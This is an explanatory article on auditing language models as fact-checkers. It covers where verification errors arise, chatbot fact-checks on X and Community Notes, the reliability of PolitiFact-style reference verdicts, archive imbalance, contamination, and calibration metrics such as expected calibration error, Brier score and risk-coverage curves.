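# Auditing language models as fact-checkers: calibration, partisan skew and contested claims

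## How a language model checks a claim, and what an audit has to measure

Fact-checking is the practice of testing a public statement against evidence and publishing the result. Specialist outlets such as PolitiFact, in the United States, employ people to do it. Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of the work. In the usual design, one stage searches for evidence and another judges the claim against that evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to a 2018 competition called FEVER. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry out both stages and explain the result in ordinary prose. People now ask them whether posts, headlines and politicians' statements are true, and on the social network X some of the answers appear under the posts.

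An audit tests such a checker from outside. The auditors pick claims and record the model's verdict on each, such as true, false, mixed or not enough information. They then compare it with a reference verdict, which they treat as correct and usually take from professional fact-checkers or a panel. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a typical audit, which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims by asking them to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each one. Counting matches is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show where the wrong answers came from.

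### One claim, step by step

AVeriTeC, a research collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, includes a claim about how Nigeria, a federal country, shares out its revenue: "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)". In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran 293 claims, including this one, through a checker that let them see at which stage an error arose. The checker got this seemingly simple claim wrong for a reason unrelated to Nigeria.

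A checker first has to extract the claim from a speech, post or thread and state it so that it can stand alone. A claim about government revenue, for example, needs to name the country, because a search could otherwise return Indian or American budgets. The checker also has to work out which revenue and which year are meant, and if it gets these wrong, it will give a sound verdict on the wrong claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, illustrate the problem with an invented sentence in which John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find his opposition to rules on AI or healthcare, and the checker may then rate the claim false although the original sentence was accurate. They therefore count missing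 context as important if restoring it would change the verdict.

Some systems also split a long claim into parts and judge each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that a bad split, or a wrong label on one part, can make the overall verdict wrong. Other systems try to filter out statements that nobody could check, but miss some. In the error analysis of *ContextClaim* (2026), a method for detecting checkable statements, opinions and calls to action made up 27% of the statements it wrongly marked as checkable. One was a tweet that praised a presidential vaccine mandate as a bold move that would save countless lives. The tweet names real things, and background text about them pushed the system towards marking it as checkable.

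The next step, in systems that have it, is retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a database for the model to read before it answers. For the Nigerian claim, a useful document would give the states' share for the right year, or the sums needed to work it out. Poor retrieval often lowers accuracy. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the documents that systems had found with ones that human annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. Bad documents can also be worse than none. On a set of climate claims from social media, the two language models they tested, both Llama models from 2024, did worse with retrieved passages than with the claim alone.

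Pavlíček and colleagues found that search can also lower accuracy by returning pages that are on the right subject but don't settle the claim. They checked the same claims twice, first against small collections holding only the annotators' evidence, then against full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the set of claims. On the Wikipedia claims, the model did about as well as before where evidence existed, and nearly all the loss came from claims whose reference verdict was "not enough information". The model should have abstained on these, that is, declined to call them true or false because the evidence was too weak. With the full collection, it often called them true or false anyway. In one set, it handled 24 of 34 such claims correctly with the small collection but only 6 with the full one.

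The model then weighs what it has read against its prior, which is what it would answer from training alone. A good prior protects against a junk web page, but a stale one can override a newer and better document. If a model absorbed an old Nigerian revenue formula in training, a wrong verdict might come from that memory or from a bad source, and an auditor could not tell which from the label alone. Outdated knowledge is a practical problem on X, where Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, observed users arguing with the chatbot Grok over mistakes that often came from a gap in its knowledge of current events.

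A model can misjudge a claim even when it has all the evidence. With the small stores, the main procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed, and in 56 of them the model had the full reference evidence. In some of these cases it failed to make a short inference, such as dividing one stated count by another to check a percentage, or calling a story false given proof that it began on a satirical site. Pavlíček and colleagues caution that the model may be applying a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did, and that which standard is right is a question of policy.

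Last, the system returns a verdict, some reasons and sometimes a confidence, and these may not agree. On a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict field read "supported". A safety rule detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information", which was also wrong. The Nigerian claim failed at this step too. The model's verdict matched the reference, but another rule required a second review of any claim containing a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", to confirm that the speaker had really said it. The rule misclassified "states" as a verb, and the review rejected the correct verdict.

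The model in these tests had only 9 billion parameters, so its error rates should not be assumed to hold for the leading commercial systems. But other models fail in similar ways. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same evidence to ten models of up to 122 billion parameters, eight produced verdicts that contradicted their own assessment of the passages. The small model also changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims when given exactly the same requests a second time. An auditor who asks once per claim and stores only the final label would miss all of this, and might well blame the search engine for the Nigeria result.

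### Where models give verdicts

The most private setting for checking a claim is a person's own conversation with a chatbot. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and 33% of those users ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. Outsiders never see these conversations, so auditors generally have to put claims to the model themselves and hope that their questions resemble what people ask.

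Users on X can publicly ask for a fact-check by tagging Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, or the bot of the search company Perplexity, and the answer appears in the thread. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classified 17.8% of prompts to Grok from spring 2025 as requests to verify something. Four in five of the prompts they collected were replies inside an existing thread, so the bot often enters an argument already under way. Mei and colleagues, who let one exchange fall into several categories, put fact-checking at 21.7% for autumn 2025. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English fact-checking requests to the two bots in roughly eight months, so auditors have real verdicts to study.

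Models also write for Community Notes, X's system in which users write notes on posts and X shows a note when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Outside developers can connect automated writers to the system, and Li and Bakker (2026) ran one for three months for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Users have also been able to ask Grok to draft notes since February 2026, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 24 active automated accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, which wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total.

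The automated writers labelled the post misleading in every one of those notes, compared with 82.4% of human notes. R Street Institute attributes this to X's interface, which it says doesn't let automated writers mark a post "not misleading", but X's developer documentation lists that label as an option. Whatever the cause, when an automated writer leaves no note on a post, auditors can't tell whether it would have rated the post accurate or never assessed it.

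### Which claims have a right answer

Some claims are settled, meaning that the evidence has been gathered and informed people agree on it. For example, AVeriTeC includes the statement that Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, had declared its first coronavirus case as of 11 March 2020. The evidence shows no confirmed cases on that date, so the statement is false, and later cases don't change that.

Without the date, a claim on the same subject is an evolving claim, one whose truth, or the evidence for it, changes over time. "Milwaukee County has no confirmed cases" was right that day and wrong soon afterwards. War produces such claims rapidly. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a flood of recycled war footage and AI-generated videos of fake strikes while X users were turning to Grok for fact-checks. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports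 competing accounts from officials, journalists and influencers in the war that began in February 2026. A verdict from the first hour can be the best one available and still be wrong by evening. If an auditor grades it against a fact-check from the following week, the grade depends on evidence that did not exist when the verdict was given.

A claim is contested when informed people or credible sources disagree about it after seeing the available evidence. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked Grok to choose among three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence, capacity and credibility alone. Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Two people who know all three records thoroughly could still rank the candidates differently, because they weigh the records differently. Other claims are contested because the sources conflict, and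 the AVeriTeC collection has a separate label for these. Automated systems handle such claims badly. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the collection's second competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 for either conflicting or insufficient evidence.

Some sentences are too vague to judge. "They will update the policy next year" can't be judged true or false until someone specifies who "they" are, which policy is meant and when the sentence was written. Metropolitansky and Larson's claim-extraction program sets a sentence aside if readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means, which seems a sensible rule for auditors too.

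Only settled claims have an uncontroversial right answer. The reference verdict on a contested claim depends on who sits on the panel, on an evolving claim it depends on the date, and on a vague claim it depends on which reading the auditor chose. Even professional labels are less reliable than they look. When Renault and colleagues had fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the error analysis of *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025), 15% of the apparent model errors were faults in the reference labels, mostly because the researchers had converted "no evidence" into "unverifiable". An audit that reports one accuracy figure for all four kinds of claim is partly measuring the choices behind its reference verdicts.

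### Confidence and partisan bias

Accuracy means little without coverage, the share of claims on which the checker gives a true or false verdict, because a checker can score well by abstaining on everything difficult. Calibration is separate from both, and measures how closely the checker's stated confidence matches how often its verdicts at that confidence are right. If a checker is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A mediocre checker can be well calibrated if its stated confidence is low enough to reflect its errors, while a good checker can be badly calibrated if it is overconfident. For example, if a checker gives 99% confidence to verdicts that are right 90% of the time, a platform that acts only on these "near-certain" verdicts will make ten times as many mistakes as it expected.

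Arguments about partisan bias often run together three different measurements:

- The verdict-rate gap is the difference between two political groups in how often the checker calls their claims false.
- The error-rate gap is the difference between the groups in how often the checker judges their claims wrongly.
- An identity effect is a change in the verdict on an identical claim when only the speaker or party label changes.

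If 40 of every 100 checked claims from one party are false and 20 of every 100 from the other, a perfect checker has a verdict-rate gap of 20 points but no error-rate gap and no identity effect. A checker that is never given the speaker's name can still make more errors about one party because its sources cover that party's subjects poorly. A checker whose verdicts change with the speaker's name can still have equal verdict rates and equal error rates for both parties if its mistakes cancel out.

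Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, which is a verdict-rate gap. Finding out whether the bots also made more mistakes about those posts requires trustworthy reference verdicts for both parties. Auditors can test for an identity effect with only minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single feature such as the speaker's party. This test needs no reference verdicts, so it works even for contested claims.

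How much of this an audit must establish depends on whether the model's verdict will be used to inform a reader, label a post, or reduce the number of people who see it. Someone who asks a chatbot can follow up the sources or ignore the answer. A label reaches everyone who sees the post, and reducing the post's reach affects people who never learn that there was a verdict. Even informing a reader can do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's checks lowered belief in true headlines it had wrongly called false, and raised belief in dubious headlines when it was unsure.

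## Tests against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers

Auditors who need thousands of reference verdicts usually take them from a fact-checking outlet's archive. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for the PolitiFact audit mentioned earlier, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They collected 24,611 claims, nearly everything PolitiFact had rated between its launch in 2007 and October 2024, and used 6,137 of them to compare models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

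### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's six ratings

Each model received a claim, the name of whoever made it and short definitions of PolitiFact's ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire", which PolitiFact reserves for claims that are false and ridiculous. The model could also answer "not enough information". Some models answered from memory, some wrote out a chain of reasoning first, and some could search the web. In another condition, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database the researchers had built.

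They scored the answers with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the labels. For each label, precision is how often the model is correct when it uses that label, and recall is the share of claims with that reference label that the model labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. A perfect score is 1.

Macro F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one, which stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the most common label. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a set of scientific claims of which 50.4% are labelled "not enough evidence". A program that always gives this answer is 50.4% accurate. Its F1 is about 0.67 on that label and zero on the other two, so its macro F1 is only 0.22.

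Macro F1 is also a harsh measure on PolitiFact's scale, because it penalizes a model as much for rating a "mostly false" claim "false" as for rating it "true". Low scores therefore show that a model can't reproduce PolitiFact's gradations, but not how often it mistakes true claims for false ones.

These are the scores of nine of the configurations that DeVerna and colleagues tested:

| Model | Macro F1 without summaries | Macro F1 with six summaries |
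|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning added 0.06 on average, though one Google model did slightly worse with it. The gains from web search, which DeVerna and colleagues call moderate, varied widely between models. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, while Google's models did a little worse with it and almost never cited a page.

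Part of GPT-4o Search's score comes from finding published fact-checks. In 46% of its responses, it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim it was checking. This is useful to someone who asks about an old claim, but it doesn't help with claims that nobody has checked yet.

The summaries raise the same problem in a stronger form. Each one ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict" and the verdict itself, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of the claims. A program that found the matching summary and copied its label would have been right up to 98% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can map good evidence to the correct label and that their main limitation is access to the right information. They may well be right about access, but the experiment can't show that models can map evidence to labels, since the models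 could copy the label from the summary. A better test would remove the verdict from the summaries, along with any sentence that restates it.

Most of the remaining errors involve the distinction between "false" and "pants on fire". When given summaries, GPT-4o Search correctly rated at least 93% of the claims in every category except "pants on fire", where it correctly rated 64% and seems to have rated most of the others "false". Because these two ratings differ in how ridiculous a claim is, *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) merges them before scoring any model.

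Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, ran a simpler version of the lookup test, in which models labelled 600 statements true, false or unclear. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the researchers gave each model the right article. This was the published fact-check for false statements and the original news story for true ones, so the task was close to reading comprehension. When the models had to look things up in Wikipedia instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially for statements from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

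The models were poor at judging when to abstain in the PolitiFact test. DeVerna and colleagues counted "not enough information" as the right answer whenever the database had failed to return the matching summary. This happened for only about 3% of claims, and the models often rated those claims anyway. When they abstained, the database had often returned the matching summary.

DeVerna and colleagues also scored the websites that the two GPT search models cited. Each site got a reliability score from NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, and a political score between −1 and +1, based on whether Democratic or Republican Twitter users had shared its links. The citations clustered at full reliability and a political score of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's scores. The leftward skew remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact and when they used a different list of reliability ratings.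 According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, NewsGuard rates nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible.

The political score describes a site's audience, not its content. The skew could come from the models, the search engines behind them, or a tendency of reliable sites to have left-leaning readers. DeVerna and colleagues do not determine which. A skew in the sources also does not show that the models' error rates differ by party.

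All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The low scores from memory are best read as results for that generation of models.

### More languages, newer models

PolitiFact covers American politics in English. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages from fact-checkers around the world and gave them to five models, all now outdated as well. They had to convert hundreds of local verdicts to a common five-point scale. PolitiFact's "half true", for example, became "partly false/misleading".

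GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The 73% must therefore refer only to the claims it answered, so it gave a correct verdict on about 42% of the whole set. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right on 63% of the claims it answered and declined only 10%, so it was correct on about 56% of the whole set. Which model is the better fact-checker depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with no verdict.

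All five models also misjudged claims stated as fact more often than claims worded as opinion, which is the result the paper's title refers to. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the claims and classed 60% as opinion, which seems high for material that professionals had chosen to fact-check. Saju and colleagues reviewed 50 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 48. The link between wording and errors is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which topics people tend to state as fact.

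The broadest comparison of newer models is *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Lenz, a company that sells fact-checking. Lenz has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots contradict one another, though it has published its data for others to check. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested five models with web search (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5) on 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz's platform since May 2026. The models had to rate each claim true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false, and could not abstain. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a usable answer on 145 claims, so Lenz sent those to an older Claude model, which left 997 claims with five verdicts each.

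At least one model disagreed with the others on 63% of these claims, usually by one step, such as true versus mostly true. Two models were at least two steps apart on 23% of claims, and on 3% one model rated the claim true and another rated it false. Lenz also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when the raters always agree. The models' alpha was 0.77, a little below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally want before they rely on coded data.

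Lenz had no reference verdicts, so it could not measure accuracy, but the disagreement between models limits how accurate they can have been. If each claim has one correct label, models that give different labels can't all be right. Even if the most common verdict on every claim was correct, the other verdicts in Lenz's table would amount to at least 1,130 wrong answers out of 4,985, or 23%. The five models can therefore have averaged at most 77% on this scale, and they may have done much worse, because the most common verdict may be wrong. This limit is less damning than it sounds, because many of the errors would be confusions between "true" and "mostly true".

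The models disagreed most about claims in the middle of the scale. When at least three of the five chose true or false, all five agreed about half the time. When the majority chose one of the three middle labels, all five agreed on between 5% and 11% of claims. Disagreement was also more common when a model reported low confidence. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, and where all five did so, their verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3% of claims. Where at least one model rated its confidence at 6 or lower, verdicts were that far apart on 54% of claims. A user who asks a single chatbot sees only one of the five confidence ratings, and the models use the confidence scale differently. Gemini's ratings averaged 9.5 and Claude's 8.2.

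A few tests of 2026 models have reference verdicts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate posts on X and checked the model against PolitiFact, with the ratings reduced to true and false. Its macro F1 was 0.725. The model correctly labelled 91% of the false claims but only 66% of the true ones. The average of the two rates is 78%, near the top of the 62% to 79% range for seven commercial models in *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026).

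DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when sorting PolitiFact claims into two categories. The claims and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, one would have expected a larger gap between GPT-3 and newer models after three years of rapid progress. One possible reason is that using fact-checkers' verdicts as the reference limits how high a model can score.

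### How good the reference verdicts are

Scholars were arguing about the quality of fact-checking well before anyone automated it. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler accused fact-checkers of bad habits, such as treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and rating predictions. They attributed these habits to a naive belief that political facts are unambiguous, so that any politician who disagrees with the fact-checker's reading must be lying to some degree.

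Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied to Uscinski and Butler in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She objected that they had drawn examples from outlets that didn't fact-check regularly or consistently, and that they had relied on anecdotes instead of counts. She also reported her own study, in which fact-checkers who examined the same material were highly consistent with one another.

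Amazeen's evidence answers the charge that verdicts are arbitrary but doesn't fully show that they are right, because fact-checkers consult similar sources and read one another's work, so they may share mistakes. The complaint about compound statements still applies to any audit that uses PolitiFact's scale. If a senator makes two assertions in a sentence and one is false, "half true" is a reasonable summary, but so is "mostly false" if the false assertion matters more.

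Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. *FACTors* (2025), a paper on a large collection of fact-checks, gives the sample size as 1,503 articles. Both outlets had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "half true" and "mostly false" range. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.52, a level of agreement Lim considered far too low for social science.

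Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two outlets each called 90% of claims false at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only 0.5. Kappa can therefore be low even when most verdicts match, especially in an archive where nearly all the claims are false.

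Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) searched more than 24,000 fact-checking articles from 2016 to 2022 and found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact appeared to have checked. The two outlets gave 521 of them the same rating. After the researchers allowed for small differences between the rating scales, only one claim had contradictory verdicts.

The same two outlets therefore agree on 70% of claims or on nearly all of them, depending on how finely one reads the labels. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, which compared the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump. The outlets agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but never disagreed on whether it was true. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, conceded in response to Lim's early draft that "assigning a rating is an editorial,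 not a scientific, method". That seems right for the steps between "mostly true" and "mostly false", but too modest about the ratings at either end of the scale.

Agreement among fact-checkers depends as much on the choice of claims as on the number of labels. Markowitz and colleagues looked only at statements that the outlets had listed as false or misleading, which left little room for a dispute about truth. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) examined tweets under which users had posted links to more than one professional fact-check, and found that the fact-checks agreed 97.9% of the time on whether the tweet was misleading. These tweets were mostly widespread rumours that several outlets thought worth debunking. Renault and colleagues found far lower agreement on ordinary posts from X. For 188 posts from their study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports 59.3% agreement among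 the fact-checkers, hardly more than the 57.9% agreement between Grok and the fact-checkers.

An auditor can work out how much a faulty reference distorts a score. Let a be the share of claims on which the model is really right, and e the share on which the reference verdict is wrong. Assume that there are two labels, and that the model is no more likely to err where the reference does. The model then matches the reference when both are right or when both are wrong:

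measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is right 95% of the time, scored against labels that are wrong 10% of the time, would match the labels at a rate of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The audit would then report an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%. A perfect model would score only 90%. Label errors also reduce the measured differences between models. A model that is right 85% of the time would score 78%, so the true ten-point gap between it and the first model would appear as eight points.

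An auditor who knows e, the share of the fact-checkers' labels that are wrong, can calculate the model's true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). But e is hard to know, and disagreement between two fact-checkers gives only a rough idea of it. The formula also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the fact-checkers' errors, which is doubtful, and badly wrong for a model that looks up the answer. A model that copied every label from PolitiFact would score 100% against those labels however many were wrong. If 10% were wrong, a model that was right about every claim would score only 90%.

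### What an archive leaves out

Fact-checkers look for claims that seem false, so their archives hold few true ones. Wack and Warren cite figures from the Penn State study, in which "true" and "mostly true" made up 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of those from Snopes. In the sample that DeVerna and colleagues used, which goes back to 2007, the share was 25%. When the researchers behind *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) wanted 200 claims for each PolitiFact rating, they found only 165 rated "true" between January 2021 and October 2024. The imbalance is greater still in ClaimReview, a shared format in which outlets around the world publish their fact-checks. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) counts 214,646 claims there, of which 76.3% are false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. (Critics also say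 that the outlets pick on one party, a charge that *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined with 35,014 of their verdicts.)

The claims people ask chatbots to check look quite different. Wack and Warren collected posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of them and called 51.4% of those true. In the Lenz study, the share of claims rated simply "true" ranged from 32% for Perplexity's model to 60% for Gemini. Some of the models' verdicts are surely wrong, but they make it very unlikely that users ask mainly about falsehoods.

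The share of false claims in a test matters a great deal when a model is too ready to say "false". Suppose GPT-5.4 always recognised 91% of false claims and 66% of true ones, as it did on PolitiFact's claims. In an archive where 90% of the claims are false, it would be right 88% of the time, and only 4% of its "false" verdicts would be mistaken. If half the claims were true, its accuracy would fall to 78%, and 27% of its "false" verdicts would be mistaken. An audit based on the archive would therefore miss most of the harm the model did to accurate posts.

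When an archive is lopsided, a program can also score well by always giving the most common verdict. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 66% of the time.

The archives have also been online for years, and models may have absorbed them in training, a problem researchers call contamination. The usual remedy is to test only on claims published after a model's training data ends. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*. They gathered 901 claims that fact-checkers had published in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, and compared the evidence in it with that in the professional article. Where the two matched closely on three measures, they marked the claim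 as potentially contaminated.

Between 17% of the claims (for GPT-5.2) and 29% (for Alibaba's Qwen3.5) fell into this group, even though the claims were recent. Some were old stories recirculating, such as one about an English town that cancelled its New Year fireworks in 2022 to avoid disturbing a walrus. Others were new but could be checked against older facts. For example, a model that has learned Barron Trump's year of birth and the minimum age for senators can easily reject a rumour that he had announced a run for the Senate in 2028.

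He and colleagues then let the models search the web and compared their results on contaminated and uncontaminated claims. Every model was 5 to 11 points less accurate on the uncontaminated claims, though for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the drop could have been due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash had the best macro F1 on the contaminated claims, while GPT-5.2 had the best on the uncontaminated ones.

Contamination may be too strong a word for some of this. Rejecting the Senate rumour by simple arithmetic, for example, is good fact-checking. But the score may not predict how well a model handles new claims, because a model that does well on claims it can settle from memory may do badly when it has to find and weigh fresh evidence.

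For the strictest test, He and colleagues kept only the 154 claims that were uncontaminated for all six models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1, at 0.56, and Gemini 3 Flash had the best accuracy, at 64%. The reference verdict was "refuted" for 68% of these claims, so a program that always gave that answer would have been more accurate than every model. Its macro F1 would have been only 0.27, well below every model's, so the models did distinguish between verdicts to some extent. With only 154 claims, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

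A matching label also doesn't show how the model reached it. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, reports that GPT-5's reasoning aligned with that of human fact-checkers in only 19% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7's in 12%. Most of the reasoning that differed was still relevant, sufficient and grounded in evidence.

Fact-checkers' archives are least helpful for testing models on contested claims. PolitiFact's scale has no rating for such claims, so its editors have to rate them somewhere between true and false or not rate them at all. AVeriTeC has a label for conflicting evidence, but it applied to at most seven of the 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues drew from the dataset. Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers* describes a case in which PolitiFact did rule on a contested claim. Its fact-check, published in September 2020, relied on researchers who said that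 nobody could have manipulated the coronavirus. PolitiFact removed the article from its database in May 2021, explaining that the assertion was "now more widely disputed". An audit run against PolitiFact's verdict between those dates would have marked a model wrong for answering "not enough information".

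## Does stated confidence track correctness?

A checker can attach a confidence to its verdict, such as "false, 70%", instead of choosing between a flat verdict and "not enough information". A platform can then decide how high that figure must be before it labels a post. This works only if verdicts with higher confidence are wrong less often.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. At the point where the model is about to give its verdict, an auditor can add up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "true" and do the same for "false". But companies often don't expose these probabilities for their leading models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues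 (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 models.

An auditor can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number. The chatbot generates that number as text, so it may reflect how people talk about being sure more than the chance that the verdict is right. The auditor can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If eight out of ten answers call a claim false, the confidence in that verdict is 80%.

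Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared two measures of confidence in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. One was the number a model stated, and the other was how well its answer agreed with three further answers. They tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions and calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Stated confidence scored 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement scored 0.77 and 0.79.

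Repeating a question does little to expose an error when the model makes the same mistake again. All three repeat answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Seventeen errors are a small sample for ranking methods, and stated confidence did much worse on the medical exam questions in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. Older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 stated more than 80% confidence in that study whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were more often high for right answers than for wrong ones.

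Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in different words. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold, depending on the model and the wording. An audit therefore has to report the exact wording of the confidence question, and a platform that rewords its prompt in effect moves its threshold.

### The measures

For each of N claims, let p be the checker's confidence in its verdict, and let y be 1 if the verdict matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

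To calculate the expected calibration error, an auditor sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%. In each bin b, the auditor compares the average confidence with the share of verdicts that are right, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in the bin, n_b:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

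A binned calibration error of zero means that the checker's average confidence matches its accuracy in every bin. The score depends somewhat on how the auditor draws the bins, and it doesn't show whether the checker is overconfident or underconfident. To find that out, the auditor can subtract overall accuracy from average confidence; a positive difference means the checker is overconfident on average.

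The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a checker that reports 50% confidence on every claim scores 0.25. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because a checker gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

A checker that may abstain needs two more measures:

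coverage = claims with a true or false verdict / N

selective accuracy = correct verdicts / claims with a true or false verdict

A platform can usually raise selective accuracy by accepting lower coverage, and the risk-coverage curve shows how much it gains. To draw the curve, an auditor ranks the verdicts from most to least confident and works out the error rate at every level of coverage c:

risk at coverage c = wrong verdicts among the c × N most confident / (c × N)

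If correct verdicts tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, the curve stays low until coverage is nearly complete. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is again better.

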